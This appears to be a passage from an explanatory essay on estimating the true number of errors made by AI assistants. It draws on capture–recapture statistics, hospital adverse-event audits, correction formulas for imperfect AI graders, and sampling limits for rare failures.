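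Lists are also often connected. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the disease registers. A case on one list is then more likely to be on the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would also produce too low an estimate, since both rely on news coverage.

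The lists must also record the same kind of event. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, studied 5,375 patients in 14 Dutch hospitals. Reviewers of the medical records found that care had harmed 441 of them. The hospitals also had complaints, legal claims or staff incident reports about 348 of the 5,375, but only 16 patients had a report about the harm the reviewers had found. The formula would give 441 × 348 ÷ 16, or about 9,600 harmed patients, far more than the 5,375 in the study. The researchers did not make this calculation, and it would misuse the method, because patients often complain about the quality of care in general and staff often report departures from procedure. A developer who compared thumbs-down clicks with a list of factual errors could make the same mistake, since users also click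 thumbs-down because an answer is too long.

### Software inspectors and known defects

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on documents whose defects they already knew. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills's 1972 proposal to plant artificial defects before testing. If testers find half of the planted defects and 30 real ones, there are probably about 60 real defects in total. Later researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate too low. Another approach, from 1973, compares the lists of two testers who work separately.

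For their own test, Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA who had each inspected documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of a given size from the people who had read each document, estimated the number of defects from each team's overlapping lists, and compared each estimate with the true number.

The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no wild outliers. With three inspectors, the recommended method's estimates were typically 27% too low, and the largest estimate from any method was 15 times the true number. The researchers also tried to correct the estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but this was unreliable.

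These conditions were favourable because the inspectors knew the field and were looking for defects, and later stages of development had already exposed the defects in the NASA documents. Users of an AI assistant are mostly not looking for errors, and many of the errors they miss are never found.

### When some errors are much harder to catch

The most damaging assumption for AI errors is that every error has the same chance of being on a given list. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors, 200 easy to catch and 800 hard. Users and testers each have a 50% chance of catching an easy error and a 1% chance of catching a hard one. The two groups work independently, and nobody makes mistakes matching their lists.

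| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On the users' list | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| On the testers' list | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| On both lists | 50 | 0.08 | about 50 |

Users and testers have each found half of the easy errors and almost none of the hard ones. Their lists overlap so much that each group appears to have found nearly half of all errors, and the formula gives a total of 108 × 108 ÷ 50.08, or about 233. The lists contain 166 different errors, so the formula implies that 67 are still undiscovered, when the true number is 834.

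Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. With ten times as many errors in the same proportions, the estimate would be about 2,330 when the true count was 10,000, and the margin of error around that wrong number would be narrower. Making the lists more independent wouldn't help either, since they are already independent for each individual error. The estimate is too low because the same errors are hard for both groups to catch, just as lawyers and judges can both catch an invented case more easily than a misdescribed one.

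If somebody could sort the errors into easy and hard, they could apply the formula to each group separately. For the easy errors it gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200, which is right. But the two lists would share only 0.08 hard errors on average. About 92% of the time they would share none, and the formula would divide by zero. If they shared one, the estimate would be about 64 hard errors instead of the true 800.

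When errors differ in this way, the simple formula usually underestimates the total, so it is useful as a rough minimum. A developer who had found 166 errors could rightly conclude that there were at least 233. But missed matches or mistaken complaints could raise the estimate, so the minimum is safe only if someone has checked the lists.

### Models that allow for unequal detectability

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades and have developed methods that allow for some cases being harder to catch than others. Briand and colleagues recommend one called the jackknife, which uses the number of defects that only one inspector found. If that number is high, there are probably many more defects that no inspector found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations in software engineering also recommend the jackknife.

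The jackknife helps only a little in the invented example. With four independent lists instead of two, and the same chances of catching each error, the lists together contain about 219 different errors, 81 of them on only one list. The simplest version of the jackknife adds three-quarters of those 81 to the 219 and estimates a total of 280, which is better than 233 but still far from 1,000.

A latent class model goes further by assuming that the errors fall into a few hidden groups, each with its own chance of being on each list. It estimates the groups' sizes from how the lists overlap. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that the data can determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups. Separating easy errors from hard ones therefore takes at least four lists. A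 two-group model could then in principle recover the total of 1,000, but on average fewer than one hard error would be on more than one list, so the estimate would depend heavily on chance.

Suppose the assistant also makes 5,000 errors that nobody on any of the four lists can recognise. The lists would be exactly the same, so nothing in them could reveal the extra errors. The two-group model would fit them just as well and still estimate about 1,000 errors, although the true total is now 6,000.

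Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that every capture–recapture estimate has this weakness. Researchers have to assume something about how observed cases relate to unobserved ones, and they can't test that assumption with the data. Models that fit the observed lists equally well can therefore give very different totals.

Their own example is civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. Four lists, three from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, recorded 4,400 deaths between March and June 1999. The estimated total is 9,691 if two of the interview lists are independent of each other, and 16,941 under a more abstract assumption, used in an earlier analysis, about how all four lists are related.

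The researchers prefer the lower figure because they know that both organisations interviewed refugees across similar areas, and that neither tried to include or exclude people who had spoken to the other. But a modest connection between the lists would also change the estimate, which would rise to 12,942 if the odds of being on one list were 30% lower for deaths missing from the other. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing an estimate when no assumption can be justified.

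*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, can adjust for differences between victims even when some of their details are missing, but it still relies on an assumption like the abstract one in the Kosovo analysis. In both wars, researchers at least have some idea why a death might be missing from every list, for example because the family left no surviving witnesses. For AI errors, a likely reason is that the answer looked right to everyone who read it, and the lists don't show how many such answers there were.

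Another option is to count only the cases whose chance of being caught exceeds some threshold. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes this because the total is generally impossible to estimate reliably when many cases have almost no chance of being caught. With a threshold of 5%, the right answer in the invented example would be the 200 easy errors. A developer could use that figure to see how many of the errors users can notice remain unfixed, but would have to label it a count of noticeable errors, not of all errors.

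## Correcting counts by auditing a random sample

Like audits of scientific references, an audit of randomly chosen AI answers can find errors that nobody reported. Hospital researchers have used random audits for decades, and their results show how much harm a reporting system can miss.

### Patient harm that hospital staff did not report

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and physicians then examined 420 cases that might involve harm. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their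 incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals replied about 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14% (with a margin of error from 10% to 18%).

| Type of harm | Events found | Events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or confusion from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 |
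| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |
| Blood clot in a deep vein or lung | 5 | 0 |
| All types, including others | 293 | 40 |

The numbers for each type are small, but they fit the argument about detection. A fall happens at a particular moment, while a blood clot develops unseen over days. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG they worried that under-reporting could draw resources towards falls and away from harm that is harder to detect. Severity made little difference to whether staff reported an event. They reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability.

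Doctors and nurses are competent to recognise most of this harm, so lack of expertise can't be the main explanation. According to the administrators, staff probably didn't think 62% of the events needed reporting, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but didn't this time. These figures are based on administrators' opinions about events two years earlier. Some hospitals may also have lost old reports, in which case the true share captured was above 14%.

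An earlier study found that voluntary reports caught an even lower share of harmful events, 1%. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm among 795 randomly chosen patients at three leading American hospitals. In one, reviewers searched each patient's record for clues such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, and a physician confirmed whether harm had occurred. This record review found 354 of the 393 events detected by any method. An automated search of the hospitals' discharge codes found 35, and voluntary reports found four. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, including their reporting systems.

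HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, reported a much higher share. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the status of the other 16% was unclear. The 35% isn't comparable with the earlier 14%, because the follow-up also counted events that hospitals discovered without a staff report. Hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from looking for harm instead of waiting for staff to report it.

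Mandatory reporting to outside authorities didn't fix the undercount. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimates that hospitals reported only 1% of harm events to state systems. State rules covered just 12% of events, and hospitals' own systems had missed most of those. Hospitals also don't always report the events they do identify. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events in the 2025 sample to outside authorities, and they reported five.

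### Auditing the programmers and the health askers

In the invented example from the first section, programmers received a million answers, and people asking about their health received another million. Suppose experts in the relevant subject review 2,000 random answers from each group.

| | Programmers | Health askers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found | 40 | 100 |
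| Estimated error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Margin of error (95%) | 1.4% to 2.6% | 4% to 6% |
| Estimated errors in all answers | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure reports | 600 | 150 |
| Share of errors reported | 3% | 0.3% |

The audit recovers the true error rates and corrects the ranking. The margins come from the usual formula for a sampled proportion, where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of answers reviewed:

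p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of 2,000 is enough whether the assistant gave a million answers or a billion. Experts would need about 330 hours to review all 4,000 at five minutes each, which a large developer could easily afford.

HHS OIG could trace each harmful event and see whether anyone had reported it. The developer can't do this with the sample, because if users report 0.3% of health errors, only 0.3 of its 100 errors would have been reported on average. The developer has to divide all the reports by the estimated number of errors, which works only if the reports are about real errors. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, lay readers rejected so many sound answers that most complaints about health answers could well be mistaken. If only 30 of the 150 health reports concerned real errors, the true share reported would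 be 0.06%. Experts should therefore check the reports as well as the sample.

Hospital reviewers can see what happened to the patient, but a chatbot conversation usually ends before the user acts on the advice. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. An audit of answers estimates only the chance of a failure. If it finds errors in 5% of health answers, many people could have been hurt, or nearly everyone could have asked a doctor before acting.

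### Using old audits to interpret new reports

Reports arrive every day and take little effort to collect, so a developer may want to use one audit to interpret later counts. In the example, each programming report represents about 33 errors and each health report about 333. If programmers file 480 reports next month and users asking about health file 180, the developer would estimate 16,000 programming errors and 60,000 health errors. The health estimate could easily be off by 20% or more, because the audit's margin of error was that wide.

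This scaling works only while the detection and reporting probabilities stay the same. As in the example of three rounds of training, the errors that remain after an update may be harder to notice. Suppose an update reduces health errors from 50,000 to 40,000, but the share that users notice falls from 6% to 3%. Reports would fall from 150 to 60, and multiplying by 333 would give about 20,000 errors, half the true number.

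New users can cause the opposite mistake. If many nurses start using the assistant, they may notice errors that other users miss, and reports would rise even if the answers were as good as before. A developer may not know this has happened. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a general lack of information about who uses AI systems. Participants in NIST's workshops also said it was difficult for monitoring to keep up with rapid releases.

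A developer should therefore repeat the audit after releasing a new model, changing the feedback buttons, or attracting a different group of users. The repeat audit can use a smaller sample. After the update in the example, a sample of 500 health answers would contain about 20 errors, compared with about 10 estimated using the old multiplier. That difference would usually be enough to show that the multiplier was out of date.

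### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Developers often use an AI model as the grader because it can mark a million answers for less than experts charge to mark a few thousand. But it will pass some wrong answers and flag some correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it passes. Experts can estimate both by marking a smaller set of answers, called a calibration set, and comparing their marks with the model's.

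In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical tests, which have the same problem:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 10% of answers, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. At that rate, 667 of 10,000 answers are wrong. The grader flags 533 of those and 467 of the 9,333 correct answers, which adds up to the expected 1,000 flags, nearly half of them false alarms.

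The correction must be calibrated separately for each subject. An AI grader might catch 90% of programming errors but only 50% of health errors, and pass 98% of sound answers in both subjects. If 2% of programming answers and 5% of health answers were wrong, it would flag 3.8% of programming answers and 4.4% of health answers. The two subjects would look almost equally reliable because the grader would have much the same detection bias as the users.

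Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI graders. In their example, a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The uncorrected score then overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. A model that improved from 60% to 95% accuracy would seem to have improved only from 66% to 87%.

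Lee, Zeng and colleagues also calculate a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader. In one example, it takes about 200 human-marked answers to get the full width of this margin below 10 percentage points. The calibration set doesn't need the same proportion of wrong answers as everyday use, because the method estimates sensitivity and specificity separately. Developers can therefore collect extra wrong answers for it, which is useful when errors are rare.

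The errors in the calibration set have to be as hard to recognise as those in everyday use. If experts calibrate the grader on obvious mistakes, it will seem more sensitive than it is, and the corrected error rate will be too low. Reusing a calibration for a new model with more plausible errors would cause the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore allows developers to reuse a calibration for another model only if they assume that the grader behaves the same way with both.

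Small calibration sets can also make the correction useless. If the 95% specificity in the earlier example came from only 100 sound answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. At 98%, the corrected error rate would be about 10%, and at 89% it would be below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems, the specificity estimate for one film catalogue relied on only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The people labelling the titles could also see the AI grader's verdict, which may have drawn them towards agreeing with it and made the grader look more accurate than it was.

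If experts mark a random subset of the answers the AI grades, the developer can instead use prediction-powered inference. Suppose the AI grades a million answers and experts find errors in 5% of a random 500. The AI flags 9% of those 500 but 10% of the million, which suggests that the subset contains slightly fewer errors than average. The method therefore raises the 5% estimate by a fraction of that one-point difference, chosen to make the margin of error as narrow as possible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that such methods can be biased if the marked answers come from a different mix than the full set, so the methods suit a fresh audit better than an old calibration set.

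No formula can correct the error count from an automated check that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zero flags could mean that there are no errors or that the check can't catch them, and the Rogan–Gladen formula can't distinguish the two.

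The AI grader behind this check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults with the customer's cart or the order confirmation step, and the grader scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. These scores didn't affect whether a conversation passed. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The main obstacle was recording the problems rather than noticing them, as with some of the unreported harm in hospitals.

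### Planting errors to see who notices

Dividing reports by errors gives the share of errors that users reported, which depends on both the chance of noticing an error and the chance of reporting it. Researchers can separate the two by giving people answers with known errors and counting how many people notice the errors.

In the invented example, suppose 200 programmers and 200 health askers each read an answer with a planted error, and 120 programmers and 12 health askers notice it. Their detection probabilities are 60% and 6%. Programmers reported 3% of all their errors, so they reported 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, of those they noticed. For health askers, 0.3 ÷ 6 is also 5%. The gap in reports is therefore entirely due to detection, which the reports alone could not have shown. But because only 12 health askers noticed the error, their true detection probability could be anywhere from about 3.5% to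 10%.

A developer can't give real patients wrong doses to find out how many notice, and even a wrong date in a history answer could end up in a student's essay. In an experiment, researchers can ask for consent, use fictional patients, and correct the error before the volunteers leave. But volunteers may read more carefully than they would at home, and planted errors, like planted software defects, may be easier to find than natural ones. Both problems make users look better at noticing errors than they are. The developer would then underestimate the probability that users report an error they have noticed, and might blame missing reports on reluctance to complain when users had actually failed to notice the error.

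Researchers could avoid the second problem by using errors from the audit, after removing anything that identifies the original user. A developer could also contact users who had received wrong answers, correct the answers, and ask whether they had already noticed the mistakes. This wouldn't expose anyone to another error. But some users would misremember or be embarrassed to admit they had believed the answer, and others would object that someone had read their conversation.

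### What expert reviewers miss

An audit finds only errors that its reviewers can recognise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten scientists and engineers who had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system 12 questions about them. They read the answers aloud and commented on any faults, then checked the answers again using a list of error types.

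| Error | Noticed without the list | Noticed with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 of 10 | none |
| Entirely wrong answer | 6 | none |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |

All ten scientists noticed misinterpretations of their own work without help. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or dates, and only because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the list, eight found them. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small and now obsolete model, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes. But like the NeurIPS reviewers, these experts missed errors they weren't looking for.

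An audit should therefore give reviewers a list of error types and time to check sources, and perhaps leave citations to an assistant with access to a library database. Errors that take judgement to detect are harder to handle. If medical reviewers caught only 60% of the health errors in the invented audit, while programming reviewers caught 90% of the programming errors, the estimated error rates would be 3% for health and 1.8% for programming. Health answers would still look worse, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.5.

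A second group could review the same sample more thoroughly to count the errors the first group missed. At one of the hospitals, Classen and colleagues checked their method against a more detailed review of each patient's full record. The method identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, while voluntary reports identified none. Even the detailed review couldn't find harm that nobody had recorded, so Classen and colleagues treat their totals as minimums.

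### Getting access to the conversations

A developer can audit its own assistant more easily than outsiders can, but it may have promised users not to read their conversations. If it reads only the conversations it has permission to read, as Anthropic did when checking Claude's estimates of users' abilities, the sample is no longer random.

Rao and colleagues discuss several obstacles of this kind, drawing on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with participants from government, industry and universities. Conversation logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may prohibit sharing altogether. Even with names removed, times and details of what someone did can still identify them. Summaries protect privacy better but leave out details that a reviewer needs, such as the exact number when checking for a wrong dose.

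Even with full access, reviewers may not know the right answer. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct labels for deployed systems are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. A doctor reading a conversation about a headache may have to wait for a scan to know whether the advice was wrong, and the developer will probably never see the result. Workshop participants also mentioned the cost and difficulty of hiring qualified reviewers. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a field study that is exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

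Asking users for feedback avoids some of these problems, but participants in the NIST report expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to find. A developer that audited only the conversations it could easily read would have this problem too. The report collects practitioners' views and published findings, but doesn't measure how much each obstacle distorts failure counts.

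### Stating a range when data are missing

When some conversations are unavailable, a developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates instead of assuming that the missing conversations are typical. Suppose users allow reviewers to read 80% of health answers, and 5% of those are wrong. The overall error rate would be 4% if none of the other 20% were wrong, and 24% if all of them were. Apart from sampling error and reviewers' mistakes, the true rate must be within that range.

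The economist Charles Manski developed much of the theory of such bounds, and Srivastava and Sah mention them as a method that could apply to incident databases. The bounds also help interpret HHS OIG's 2025 results. Hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%, but the status of another 16% was unclear. If hospitals had captured all of those too, the share would be 51%. The hospitals' answers did not cover the other 33 of the 299 harm events, and allowing for those widens the range to 31–57%. Hospitals therefore missed at least 43% of these 299 harm events.

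Bounds are much less useful when a developer has only failure reports. If the 150 health reports are all genuine, at least 150 of the million answers were wrong, so the error rate is between 0.015% and 100%. The range for programmers is 0.06% to 100%, so the developer can't tell which group had more errors. Narrowing these ranges without an audit takes further assumptions. If people asking health questions notice at least 2% of errors and report at least 2% of those they notice, at most 375,000 answers were wrong, which is still 37.5%.

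### Failures too rare for a random sample

The hypothetical audit worked because errors were fairly common. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its assistant encourages self-harm, and reviewers find no cases in 3,000 random answers. The true rate could still be about one in 1,000, because a sample of 3,000 would then contain no cases about 5% of the time. This upper limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the sample size to get a rough estimate. If the assistant gives ten million answers a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day.

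Measuring a rare failure precisely requires a very large sample. To estimate its rate to within about 20%, reviewers have to find around 100 cases. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for harmful actions in about one in 6,000 Claude conversations. At that rate, finding 100 cases through random sampling would mean reading about 600,000 conversations. At five minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

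An AI grader can reduce the work by selecting suspicious conversations for experts to read, much as HHS OIG's nurses selected cases for its physicians. But when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If one conversation in 6,000 contains a failure, a million conversations contain about 167 failures, and a grader that wrongly flags one sound conversation in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Experts can sort through those, but the failures the grader misses are a bigger problem because experts never see them.

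Suppose the grader flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and experts confirm that 300 of those are failures. The experts then read 3,000 random conversations from the 998,000 that the grader passed and find no failures. By the rule of three, those 998,000 could still contain almost 1,000 failures, so the total could be from 300 to about 1,300. To lower the upper limit on missed failures to 100, experts would have to read about 30,000 of the passed conversations and find no failures.
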